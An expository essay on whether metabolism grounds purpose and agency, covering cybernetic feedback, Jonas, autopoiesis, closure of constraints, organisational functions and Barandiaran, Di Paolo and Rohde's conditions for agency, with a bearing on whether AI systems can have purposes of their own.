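# Metabolism as the basis of agency, and whether AI systems can have purposes without it

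## What it means to call metabolism the lowest level of purpose

Metabolism is the network of chemical reactions by which a living thing uses matter and energy to rebuild itself. Several schools in the philosophy of biology and in cognitive science hold that purpose begins with it. A living cell has to keep working to keep existing, so some outcomes are good or bad for the cell itself. On this view, habits, skills and plans grow out of that condition. The idea has roots in Immanuel Kant's philosophy and took its modern form in the second half of the twentieth century. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now predict and plan without a metabolism.

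A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on when the room is too cold. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. As Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) point out in *Defining Agency*, all that reaches the cell in a sugar gradient is a succession of changes in concentration, which go together with changes in the rotation of the flagella. The cell tends to keep its course while the concentration rises and to turn in a random direction sooner when it falls, so over many runs it tends to end up where there is more sugar. Considered purely as control loops, the thermostat and the bacterium are much alike, because each registers a deviation and does something that reduces it.

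A thermostat and a swimming bacterium differ in what happens when their corrections fail. If a thermostat's switch sticks, the people in the cold room suffer, but the thermostat stays in the same state as before. A bacterium that finds no food runs short of the materials and energy it needs to replace its own parts, and eventually it falls apart. A single failed run does not kill it, and a cell in a rich broth can do without swimming for a while. But swimming is part of how the cell keeps itself in existence, whereas the thermostat's existence does not depend on whether the room reaches 20 degrees.

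*Self-production*, or autopoiesis, is the property of a system whose processes make the components and the boundary that keep those processes going. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting substances together so that the reactions can continue. The cell's atoms are replaced while the pattern of production stays, so Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, locates the cell's identity in that pattern rather than in its matter. Processes are *precarious* when they would run down if the system they belong to stopped sustaining them. A cell's reactions are precarious in this sense, whereas the metal and plastic of a thermostat stay as they are when the power is off.

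Precariousness alone is not enough for purpose. A tornado is a pattern of moving air that helps to keep itself going as it dissipates energy, but it disappears when the weather changes and, as Barandiaran remarks, can do nothing to survive. It is precarious but doesn't correct deviations. The bacterium corrects deviations as the thermostat does, but unlike the thermostat it is precarious, and this gives the correcting a point.

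This suggests two ways of having a purpose. A purpose is *intrinsic* when its standard of success comes from the system's own organisation, and *derivative* when a thing has it only because some other agent gave it or reads it into the thing. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* classes the purposes of thermostats and guided missiles as derivative, since designers fix their goals. Fulda defines purposiveness by persistence (holding a course towards an end-state despite disturbance) and plasticity (changing the course when circumstances require it). A guided missile has both, and so does a cheetah chasing a gazelle, which would have turned left had the gazelle jumped left. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a purpose is intrinsic, and one also has to ask where the goal comes from.

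One objection is that natural selection set the bacterium's goals much as an engineer set the missile's. Fulda assumes that the evolutionary history of a trait and the intrinsic purposiveness of an organism are separate problems, though he grants that others may contest this. The assumption seems defensible here. Selection explains how the swimming mechanism arose, but selection is not an agent with a use for the sugar, and the living cell can starve whatever its ancestry.

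### Purpose as feedback, and what Jonas thought it left out

Kant had already contrasted organisms with machines in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). One wheel of a watch moves another but does not make it, and a broken watch does not mend itself, while the parts of a tree produce and maintain one another. Kant called such a self-organising being a natural purpose. But he did not claim that purposes are at work in nature. He held that human beings cannot make sense of an organism without judging it as if it served an end, and that this is a fact about human judgement. Weber and Varela write in *Life after Kant* (2002) that it has since become customary to treat the purposiveness of organisms as something the observer adds. They find the same "as-if" in *teleonomy*, biologists' later word for apparent goal-directedness.

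Cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication, offered a way around Kant's reservation. Its founding paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which extrapolated from tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). The paper proposed that purposeful behaviour in the full sense is behaviour under negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal steers the next movement at each moment. The standard complaint against talk of purposes in science was that it required a future event to cause a present one, and negative feedback does not require this. The proposal also accounts for how such behaviour can fail. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its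 target in ever wider swings, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow saw the same failure in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow ranked purposeful behaviour from simple reaction to foresight. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to but, as far as anyone can tell, does not extrapolate its path. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Using a sling or a bow takes still higher-order prediction. They thought it likely that rats and dogs cannot manage the third or fourth order, and possible that humans can go much further. They applied the same ranking to machines because they saw no qualitative difference that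 would call for a separate one.

Metabolism does not appear in this ordering because Rosenblueth and colleagues looked at what an object does to its surroundings and how that relates to what the surroundings do to it, and deliberately left out how the object is organised inside. When they did compare the insides of organisms and machines, they listed differences of material and engineering: proteins and colloids against metals, ions against electrons, and the millions of rods and cones in an eye against the single scanning beam of a television. They did not mention that an organism makes its own parts. They also called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful, meaning that the goal plays a part in how the torpedo works, as it does not in how a gun works. They did not ask who or what supplied the goal, and by the definition given above the torpedo's purpose is derivative.

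The philosopher Hans Jonas objected that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or idle, but an organism has to stay active because its existence consists in that activity. A homing torpedo has a sensor, a rudder and an error signal connecting them, but it does not need the target. Jonas thought that metabolism gives organisms such a need. In a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, he says of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

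Jonas also ranked organisms, with metabolism at the bottom. Barandiaran summarises the ranking under Jonas's phrase "needful freedom". As organisms become more capable, from animal movement to human imagination, the distance between a need and its satisfaction grows, and so do the number of needs and the ways an organism can come to harm. Amoeba, cat and human being come in the same order as in the cybernetic scheme, but Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked behaviour by how much it has to extrapolate, whereas Jonas ranked organisms by how far they can go to meet needs they already have. In his sense, calling metabolism the lowest level of purpose means that a system needs it to have anything to aim at, not that it is a cruder kind of aiming than feedback.

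The weak point is the support Jonas gave for this. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), a paper on his quarrel with cybernetics, Jonas grounded the reality of purpose in phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view, and not in scientific explanation. In his view, we know what need is because we are living bodies ourselves, and so we can recognise it in other organisms. This offers little independent evidence to someone who doubts that a bacterium literally has needs.

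In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis, which defines a living system by self-production and describes its organisation without appealing to experience. *Living Systems*, a paper comparing the theory with its successors, describes their original view as a strict naturalism in which living things, like everything else in nature, exist without goals or intentions. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, he and Andreas Weber argued that purpose is a real biological feature, inseparable from the process by which a living thing establishes its own identity.

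Enactivists, who study mind as the activity of a living body in its surroundings, have largely followed the later Varela. *Living Systems* argues against them that the dynamics of organism and environment do not justify the language of purpose they base on it. This is a serious difficulty, because the fact that a cell will disintegrate without sugar does not obviously imply that it *ought* to take in sugar. A candle will go out without oxygen, and few people would say it has a goal. Proponents of the organisational approach answer with *closure of constraints*, an arrangement in which structures such as membranes and enzymes each depend on others in the set for their upkeep. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, which defends this approach, claims that closure gives biological purpose the place in the causal order that Kant denied it.

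### Three claims in one phrase

"Metabolism is the lowest level of purpose" can mean at least three things, and writers on the subject pass easily from one to another.

The *historical claim* is that metabolism came first. In its strong form, this is a claim about the origin of life. Barandiaran's "metabolism first school" treats self-maintaining reaction networks as central to that origin, while other researchers begin with molecules that copy themselves, such as RNA. That dispute is still open. But an ordering from metabolism to foresight requires only the much weaker claim that cells were metabolising long before any animal could plan, which nobody disputes.

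The *dependence claim* is that the higher capacities of organisms rely on metabolism. This is also true and mostly uncontroversial. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a person whose brain loses its blood supply falls unconscious within seconds. In a richer version of the claim, metabolism guides behaviour as well as powering it. Barandiaran and colleagues mention mechanisms that monitor an organism's metabolic state and adjust its behaviour accordingly. In hunger, for example, a metabolic need determines what an animal looks for.

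The *constitutive claim* is that nothing without metabolism, or something like it, has purposes of its own. Only this claim has implications for machines. Even if metabolism came first, purposes could later arise without it, just as a quartz watch is a clock although the earliest clocks ran on shadow and water. Human foresight stops when metabolism stops, but a chess program also stops when the power fails, and that doesn't show whether it has aims. Even the richer version of the dependence claim describes how organisms come by their goals and leaves open whether something else could come by goals differently. The constitutive claim could be true even if the strong historical claim is false. If self-copying molecules did precede metabolism, it might still be that nothing had a purpose until metabolism arose.

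The claims also need different kinds of support. Fossils, geochemistry and laboratory work on protocells (simple models of early cells) can provide evidence about the historical claim, and physiology can provide evidence about the dependence claim. The constitutive claim needs an argument about what having a purpose consists in. Evidence that life began with metabolism, or that thinking uses energy, gives it almost no support.

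Theorists disagree about whether agency requires metabolism, something like it, or neither. Alvaro Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, philosophers of biology at the University of the Basque Country, hold that only systems that produce themselves chemically are agents. They define agency as a system's regulation of its own exchanges with its surroundings under norms set by its own organisation. In *Defining Agency*, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde treat life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. They allow that patterns of neural activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits might also form self-sustaining networks. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, requires neither metabolism nor an equivalent. He looks for goals in any substrate, living or not, and compares agents by the size of the largest goal they can pursue.

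Of these positions, only Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo's makes metabolism itself strictly necessary. If they are right, a computer program has no purposes of its own, however far ahead it predicts, and its foresight comes from the people who build and use it. Barandiaran and Di Paolo leave room for an artificial agent in principle, though existing machines do not easily qualify. Barandiaran does not base a theory of agency on robots because they need human beings for their design and continued existence. Dependence on others cannot be the whole reason, since a newborn kitten would die without its mother. But the kitten builds its own body from her milk, and no robot in ordinary use makes its own parts from what its owners supply.

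## How a self-producing system gets norms of its own

A norm is a standard that a process can meet or fail to meet. Laws of nature are different, because nothing can fail to obey them. Water, for example, cannot run downhill badly. Anyone who thinks a bacterium has norms of its own therefore has to explain how it can obey physical law at every moment and still go wrong by a standard that no observer has supplied. Defenders of the organisational approach try to explain this in steps, beginning with things that plainly have no norms.

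### Things that last and things that must keep going

A rock lasts because chemical bonds hold it together. Barandiaran calls such things conservative structures and includes planetary systems, which gravity holds together. Once formed, a conservative structure stays as it is until a disturbance overcomes those forces. Nothing has to happen inside the rock for it to persist, and it does no work.

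*Dissipative structures* last only while energy flows through them. The standard example is the Bénard cell. When a thin layer of liquid sits on a warm plate, heat at first passes upwards by conduction and the liquid as a whole stays still. As the plate gets hotter, small chance movements grow instead of dying away, and the liquid forms rolling cells that carry heat upwards faster than conduction did. The cells vanish if the plate cools. The circulation in each cell sweeps along the molecules whose movements make it up. Barandiaran thinks this justifies the "self" in "self-organisation", because the plate supplies heat but no pattern, and the pattern helps to maintain itself.

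A tornado is also a dissipative structure, but when its energy supply weakens, no part of it acts to restore the supply. It has enough power to tear the roof off a house, but it hardly has parts that could respond in this way. In a Bénard cell, any molecule does what any other would do in its place, so the cell has in effect one part, the pattern, whose one job is to keep itself going. One part can make up for the failure of another only if a system has at least two parts with different jobs.

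A self-producing network can accumulate specialised parts through chemistry, without anyone choosing them. A molecule's shape, which is itself a small conservative structure, determines what the molecule reacts with, so different molecules contribute differently to the network. Some are catalysts, which speed up a reaction and come out of it unchanged. If a chance collision produces a new molecule that catalyses one of the reactions leading to its own production, its concentration will rise, while a molecule that contributes nothing has no such advantage.

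Barandiaran doesn't draw a sharp line here. Large rotating thunderstorms have distinguishable parts and something like a history. So do reaction-diffusion spots, patches of chemical that hold their form as they consume fuel. But both tend to be short-lived, adapt little, and leave behind nothing that could be reproduced.

### Work that rebuilds the things that make work possible

Coal burned under the boiler of a steam engine turns a wheel because the cylinder lets the expanding steam move only one way, against the piston. The chemist Peter Atkins described work as a constrained release of energy. Kathryn Nave's doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (University of Edinburgh, 2022), uses this idea to explain how a structure can be a cause without being an event. Without the cylinder, the same energy would spread out as heat and the wheel would stand still, even though the cylinder doesn't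 do anything at a particular moment, as a struck match does.

A constraint is a structure that channels a process without the process using it up. Making constraints takes work. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman saw that in living things, constraints channel energy into work and some of that work builds constraints, forming a *work-constraint cycle*. In the textbook work cycle of a heat engine, as Moreno and Mossio (2015) note in *Constraints and Organisational Closure*, someone outside controls the steps and the gas returns to its starting state. Kauffman's cycle also rebuilds the apparatus itself.

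In a cell, enzymes break down glucose, releasing energy that other reactions use to build molecules that would not form unaided, including more enzymes. Without enzymes, sugar reacts with oxygen so slowly that a bowl of it can sit in a kitchen for years. Nave stresses that the energy-releasing and energy-absorbing reactions must also keep pace with each other. A cell needs many such couplings in step at once, which is why cells do not form whenever conditions are right, as tornadoes do.

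Moreno and Mossio add that work differs from heat in that its energy is still available for use, and "use" seems to presuppose a user. The user of a steam engine is whoever wants the wheel turned. A cell has at least a candidate user inside it, the set of structures that the work rebuilds.

But a river also cuts its own bed, using energy that the bed channels, and nobody thinks a river has norms. Explaining what a cell has that a river lacks requires a more exact account of how constraints depend on one another.

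### Closure of constraints

El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, give the formal definition of a constraint, which they credit to Mossio and colleagues. A structure C is a constraint on a process P if it meets two conditions at the time scale on which P takes place:

- *Conservation:* P does not alter the properties of C on which C's effect depends.
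- *Causal power:* P goes observably differently under the influence of C than it does without C.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They direct about 5.6 litres of blood around the human body three times a minute, and one circuit leaves them largely unchanged. Over a longer period they wear and the body repairs them. An enzyme changes shape while it catalyses a reaction, returns to its original state, and eventually degrades. It counts as a constraint at time scales longer than the reaction but shorter than its degradation. River banks also qualify. The river erodes them over centuries, but they stay in place and steer the water during the hour it takes to flow past a village.

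One constraint *depends* on another if its repair or replacement requires the other's action. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, use this relation to say what is special about organisms. A set of constraints realises closure if two things are true of every member:

1. It depends directly on at least one other member of the set.
2. At least one other member depends on it.

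In bacteria, for example, the enzyme RNA polymerase copies genes into RNA, and ribosomes assemble proteins. Polymerase is a protein, so ribosomes assemble it, and ribosomes consist largely of RNA, which polymerase makes. Neither is used up when it works, but both eventually need replacing, and the cell cannot replace either without the other.

This pair shows only mutual dependence. Moreno and Mossio say the same of the heart and the lungs, and reserve "closure" for the whole set of mutually dependent constraints in a system. In the bacterium, this set also includes the membrane, the enzymes that make it, and much else. So neither an organ nor a pair of organs has closure of its own.

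The definition also shows where an organism ends. The rock that a limpet clings to affects the limpet, but the limpet does not maintain the rock, so the rock is outside the set. An abandoned nest needed a bird to build it but no longer does anything for the bird, so it is outside too. El-Hani and colleagues point out that this boundary is functional and need not coincide with the skin or any other surface.

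A system with this kind of closure can still eat, breathe and excrete, because only the dependence among its constraints is circular, while matter and energy flow through it the whole time. The water cycle is a loop of processes without this closure. Sea water evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, but a cloud turns into the rain instead of steering its formation while remaining a cloud. Moreno and Mossio conclude that the stages of the water cycle do not constrain one another, and that the sun and the soil set the conditions from outside.

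### A protocell with too little food

To show how norms enter, Barandiaran describes a *protocell*, a simplified model of the precursors of living cells, in which three reactions take place inside a membrane:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food that enters through the membrane, W is waste that has to leave, and M is the molecule the membrane is made of. A turns into B, B turns into C, and C combines with food to make two molecules of A, one of which replaces the A that began the cycle. Adding the three reactions and cancelling what appears on both sides gives F → A + M + W, so each turn of the cycle uses one food molecule and leaves the cell with one more A, one more M and one more W.

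The membrane is plainly a constraint, and the cycle as a whole arguably is too. A constraint has to survive the process it constrains, and the reactions use up A, B and C one after another. But each full turn of the cycle restores A in double the amount, ready to convert more food, as a catalyst would be. If the cycle does count as a constraint, this is a case of closure, because the cycle makes the membrane and the membrane keeps the cycle's ingredients from drifting apart.

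Barandiaran gives no rates, so any figures are only for illustration. Suppose that every minute the protocell loses 100 molecules of M through decay and 60 molecules of A through leakage, and that 80 molecules of F pass through the cycle. The cycle makes 80 M and 80 A. The cell therefore loses 20 M and gains 20 A every minute, so its contents swell while its membrane shrinks. If this continues, the membrane will burst. Other rates of feeding give these results:

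| F processed per minute | Change in M | Change in A |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −50 | −10 |
| 80 | −20 | +20 |
| 100 | 0 | +40 |

To keep its membrane, the protocell has to process at least 100 F a minute. The chemistry runs the same way in every row of the table, and no reaction misfires at 80 F a minute. That rate is too low only by comparison with 100, which comes from the rate at which this cell's own membrane decays. If the membrane were made of a tougher molecule and lost only 50 a minute, 80 would be plenty. The cell can fall short of this threshold, but the threshold is fixed by the cell's own construction, whereas somebody chooses the setting of a thermostat.

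The table also shows that extra food alone will never balance A and M, because in every row the net change in A is 40 molecules higher than in M. Since each turn of the cycle makes one of each, a cell of constant size has to lose them at the same rate. In practice A would leak faster as it built up, and at 100 F a minute it might level off once 100 A were leaking out, if the membrane could withstand the water that the extra molecules draw in. So how much food is enough depends on how leaky the membrane is, and how much membrane there is depends on the food. Barandiaran likewise says that the membrane must admit F slowly enough to avoid bursting and fast enough to keep the cycle from running down. Each part works properly only if the others stay within certain limits, and no law of chemistry guarantees that they will.

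This gives a way to say what the parts are for. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) define functions as causal relations subject to closure in living systems. On the developed version of this account, a part has a function if it exerts a constraint that helps maintain the organisation, the organisation in turn maintains the part, and the organisation realises closure. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it keeps the body alive, and the living body keeps the heart supplied and repaired. The heart's thumping noise is useful to doctors, but it is not a function because it does nothing to maintain the body.

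On the main rival account, the heart is for pumping because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Review of Biological Autonomy*, think the organisational account has the advantage of not needing this history. On the organisational account, if lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled a working copy of a human being, its heart would have a function straight away.

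The organisational account has more difficulty with malfunction. A heart that has stopped pumping no longer helps to maintain anything, so by the conditions just given it seems to have lost its function, when we want to say that it is failing to perform it. Winning and Bechtel explain that Moreno and Mossio deal with this by adding a second layer of constraints, which regulate the first. On this proposal, a part malfunctions when the organism's regulation does not adapt it to present circumstances as maintaining the whole requires. This is a reasonable solution, but it means that closure alone only distinguishes having a function from having none, and that regulation is needed to explain how a part can perform its function badly.

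### From "needed" to "ought"

The protocell will keep its membrane if it processes at least 100 F a minute, and lose it otherwise. So far this is only a fact about what the protocell needs, which doesn't by itself mean that it ought to do anything. A snowman, for example, needs to stay below freezing to last, but it does nothing wrong by melting.

Like Jonas, Nave contrasts organisms with machines, which can stand idle without coming to harm. A steam engine is active, but its existence doesn't depend on that activity, while a snowman can melt but does nothing to prevent it. A cell will perish unless its own activity prevents it.

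In Nave's example, an *E. coli* bacterium ought to avoid strong ethanol. She argues that this norm is not a human projection, because a bacterium with that organisation cannot survive in strong ethanol but can still end up in it. If engineers altered its genes so that it could live on ethanol, the norm would no longer apply. Similarly, lactose is good only for *E. coli* that have the genes to digest it, and those genes are an advantage only where lactose is available. A norm can therefore vary between individuals, and change during one individual's life, without being a matter of opinion.

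This argument does establish a standard by which things go well or badly for a cell. People can invent standards for anything, as when they call a rock a poor doorstop, but a cell's own organisation picks out one standard, because each of its parts exists only as long as the whole keeps going. This does not show that the cell has any reason to care. The rules of chess likewise determine what counts as a blunder without giving anyone a reason to play. Nave can correctly reply that a chess player can leave the board and go on living, whereas a cell cannot stop and still exist, but being unable to stop is different from having a reason to continue.

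Proponents sometimes try to close the gap by saying that a self-maintaining system's activity is intrinsically relevant to the system because the system's existence depends on it. A cell's activity is relevant to its existence, but it is relevant *to the cell* only if existing already matters to the cell, which was the point in question. Jonas could fill this gap by appealing to our own experience of need, but the organisational approach was supposed to work without that appeal. Nave herself does not expect to persuade an eliminativist, someone who thinks there are no purposes in nature.

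Closure seems to yield norms in a thin sense, in that the system's own organisation sets conditions for success and failure. It doesn't follow that the system ought to do anything in the way a person ought to keep a promise. The thin sense is still enough to distinguish intrinsic from derivative purposes, because that distinction depends only on where the standard of success comes from.

Even in the thin sense, the exact standard is disputable. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. If the norm is the individual's own persistence, spawning is a catastrophic failure, which cannot be right. Moreno and Mossio allow that closure may extend beyond the lifespan of an individual organism, so that reproduction helps to maintain an organisation that parents and offspring share. This accounts for the salmon but loses some of the appeal of the original argument, in which the thing acting was also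 the thing at risk, because the fish that spawns and dies is not the organisation that survives.

### Does closure let in too much?

Many enactivists define autonomy by the closure of *processes* instead of constraints. On this definition, an autonomous system is a network of processes in which each depends on others in the network and would run down without them. Nave objects that this is too weak. Her counterexample is a robot that plays swingball, a game in which a ball on a string swings round a pole. The robot's arm moves only when the ball comes past, and the ball keeps swinging only because the arm hits it, so the system satisfies the definition. If the robot can adjust its stroke to the wind, the system even appears to be adaptive. Nave thinks it absurd to credit this system with goals of its own.

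She argues that the definition is wrong because it leaves out the structures that carry out the activity. The robot and the swingball set do nothing to secure the electricity they run on, and if the power fails they remain intact, ready to start again. Only their activity is precarious, whereas in an organism the structures are precarious too.

In her next example, an automatic digger cuts a channel, and water running down the channel turns a wheel that powers the digger. The channel is a precarious structure, since it keeps collapsing in the poor soil and the digger has to keep clearing it. It is a constraint that needs constant work, and that work depends on the channel. But this is still not closure of constraints, because the digger and the wheel help maintain the channel while nothing in the arrangement maintains them. Closure takes at least two constraints that are both dependent and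 enabling, and here only the channel is both.

One might try to get round this by adding a second crumbling channel, so that water from each powers the upkeep of the other. Whether this counts as closure depends on the word "directly" in Montévil and Mossio's first condition. Nave has a stricter requirement, that any constraint mediating between two members of the set must itself be a member. The arrangement fails this requirement because the digger and the wheel mediate between the two channels, and nothing in the system rebuilds them. Her version of closure excludes the machines she discusses because of how they persist, regardless of their complexity or what they are made of.

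Closure does not decisively exclude tornadoes. Nave, following Moreno and Mossio, says that a dissipative structure such as a tornado has a single constraint, its overall pattern, while a cell has constraints at several time scales, with a slowly changing membrane protecting the conditions under which its short-lived enzymes work. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, say it is still controversial whether dissipative structures have some simpler form of self-determination. They consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, but concede that symbioses and ecosystems might realise it, in which case an ecosystem such as a pond could have purposes in the same sense that an organism does.

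The philosopher Justin Garson presses this worry further in what he calls the *liberality objection*. He takes the organisational account to say, roughly, that a trait has a function if what it does helps it persist. Suppose a gas leak in a laboratory knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak persists because of what it does, but nobody would say its function is to protect itself. Garson's other example is panic disorder. A panic attack makes a person more anxious, which makes further attacks more likely, so the disorder keeps itself going. By the rough definition it has a function, although it is a standard example of something gone wrong.

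Full closure of constraints handles both cases better than the version in Garson's summary does. The leak persists only because nobody mends it. It needs no rebuilding, and it does not maintain the pipe, the gas supply or anything else it depends on. Panic disorder occurs in a body that does realise closure, but closure belongs only to the whole body, so a self-reinforcing loop inside it does not gain a function merely by keeping itself going. If the systems that detect danger raise the alarm when there is none, this can count as malfunction under the theory of regulation. So neither example refutes the account, although the reply about panic disorder relies on the theory of regulation as well as on closure.

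Another reply is that closure of constraints, on a model-theoretic reading, is a very general scheme for building models of living systems, so a single counterexample cannot refute it as it could a definition. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model cannot be as general, as realistic and as precise as possible all at once, and this scheme gives up precision for generality and realism. Montévil and Ana Soto, a cancer researcher, have used it to model mammary cells growing in a culture of fibres, where the cells constrain one another both directly and by rearranging the fibres between them. If such models help biologists design and interpret experiments, it hardly matters that someone can describe a gas leak in similar terms.

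The model-theoretic reply is a persuasive defence of the biology. It is less helpful to anyone who wants closure to settle which things have purposes of their own. A good model may simplify, and may fit systems it was not made for, but the constitutive claim requires a real difference between systems that set their own norms and those that do not. Nave needs closure to mark that difference, so she cannot use this reply.

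Winning and Bechtel raise a related difficulty. The definition of a constraint requires it to change more slowly than the process it channels, but they observe that some biological systems make or repair constraints on the same time scale as those processes. They suggest following the biophysicist Howard Pattee, for whom a constraint belongs to an alternative, less detailed description of the same physical system. But if what counts as a constraint depends on the description, an observer seems to partly decide where there is closure, and therefore where there are norms. Nave anticipates this objection, arguing that the relevant time scale is that of the process itself, so the observer does not choose it. A red blood cell is a stable structure relative to the reactions inside it and part of the flow relative to the artery, and both are facts about the cell. This reply works well where the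 time scales are far apart, but where a cell rebuilds a structure as fast as the structure does its work, it is unclear whether the structure is a constraint at all.

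## How self-maintenance becomes action

Barandiaran's protocell needs 100 food molecules a minute. It loses 20 membrane molecules a minute when it gets only 80 food molecules, and 50 when it gets only 50. Suppose it bursts after losing 1,000 membrane molecules. It will last 50 minutes on the larger food supply and 20 on the smaller. An observer who knows the rates can tell which is worse, but nothing in the protocell responds to the difference, and it goes on producing itself in either case until it bursts.

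Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argued that self-production by itself gives only an all-or-nothing norm, since a system is either intact or has disintegrated. Such a system may be robust enough to survive many disturbances, but that only means they were too weak to destroy it. An organism short of food is worse off than a well-fed one although both are alive, and it usually starts looking for food well before it starves. To account for how a living system can be doing better or worse, Di Paolo added *adaptivity*, the capacity to detect a drift towards breakdown and counteract it before breakdown occurs.

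A small change would give the protocell something like this capacity. Suppose its membrane has pores that open wider as the membrane stretches, letting in more food. When feeding drops to 80 a minute, the contents swell, the pores open wider, and feeding rises again towards 100. The pores make the protocell sensitive to the threshold of 100, which would exist without them.

Adaptivity also gives activity a beginning and an end. Di Paolo describes an action as an event with four phases: the system senses a negative tendency, an adaptive mechanism starts, the tendency reverses, and the mechanism stops. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that this requires a delay between a disturbance and the damage it would do. The protocell has a 50-minute delay at 80 food molecules a minute, and without any delay it would burst before a pore could open.

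Some adaptive responses stay inside the system, as when a starving cell breaks down its own reserves. An agent must also regulate its interactions with its surroundings.

### Three conditions

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. By that definition a thermostat is an agent, with a thermometer for a sensor and a switch for an effector. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) object that such definitions rely on words like "sensing" and "acting", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They start instead with an everyday description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment, and derive three conditions from it.

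Barandiaran and colleagues call the first condition *individuality*, meaning that an agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings. An office worker can treat a table, a lamp and a computer as one system, the "workplace", but only the worker's interests make them one. They think that most robots are units in much the same way, because their parts are joined mechanically and a designer finds the whole useful. Some systems must be individuals without an observer, because otherwise each observer would need a further observer to be a system, and so on without end. A cell is an individual of this kind because it keeps producing its own parts and boundary.

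The condition of *interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be a source of what happens between it and its environment. Anything that exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings interacts with them, but a leaf that the wind carries off hasn't acted.

The remaining condition, *normativity*, requires the system to regulate the interaction by a norm of its own. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body, but unlike reaching for a glass, it is not directed at anything and so cannot succeed or fail.

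### The diver and the faller

Asymmetry is the hardest of these conditions to make precise. One proposal, which Barandiaran and colleagues find in Kauffman and in Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, is that an agent supplies and channels the energy for what it does. This fits a bacterium, which spends energy turning its flagella, but not a gliding bird. The moving air supplies most of the energy that carries the bird across a valley, and the bird's muscles only make small adjustments to its wings. Yet gliding to a particular tree is clearly something the bird does. Spending energy is not sufficient either, since a tremor uses energy but is not an action.

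Another proposal is to check statistically whether changes inside the system regularly come before changes in its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues compare a person who dives off a cliff with a person who falls off it. Only the diver acts, but after the first split second gravity and air resistance determine nearly everything about both descents, so the statistics would hardly differ unless someone collected a large sample of almost identical dives and falls.

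Their solution is to look for the asymmetry in the conditions of the interaction instead of in the interaction itself. They write this as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is a subset of Q

S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment. In the first two equations, the rate at which each changes depends on the present state of both, so neither has a special role. Q stands for all the conditions under which the interaction takes place, and p for those the system can alter. In the third equation, the change in p is a function of the system's own state. The subscript T limits this to an interval of time, because an agent need not alter the conditions at every moment.

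A simplified version of the cliff example shows how this works. Let v be a person's downward speed, let g be the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared), and let p be 1 while the rock supports the person and 0 when it no longer does. Ignoring air resistance, the rule for both people is:

dv/dt = (1 − p)g

While p is 1, both people's speed stays at zero. Once p is 0, both follow the same rule and speed up by 9.8 metres per second every second. They differ in how p went from 1 to 0. The diver's leg muscles changed it, so the change depended on S. If the edge crumbled under the faller, the change depended on E. T is short because the diver cannot put the rock back under her feet halfway down. The result also depends on the rest of Q, because the same leg movement on flat ground would have been a hop.

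For the bird, p would include the angle of its wings. The wind supplies the force, and the bird repeatedly changes how that force acts on it. The equation does not include how much energy this takes, so gliding can be an action.

Barandiaran and colleagues call altering p in this way *modulation*, which is weaker than causing the whole interaction. Modulation does not distinguish an organism from an ordinary control device. A thermostat's switch changes the conditions under which the room exchanges heat, and the switch's position depends on the thermostat's state, so individuality and normativity have to exclude the thermostat. Another limitation, which they acknowledge, is that a modeller often chooses what to treat as a parameter and what as a variable. If the wing angle were included in S with the rest of the bird's state, the third equation would be unnecessary and the bird and the wind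 would look symmetrical again. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that some constraints, such as the edge of a cliff, are hard to rewrite as variables, but they still want a more principled criterion.

### Five cases and a definition

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Agent? |
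|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

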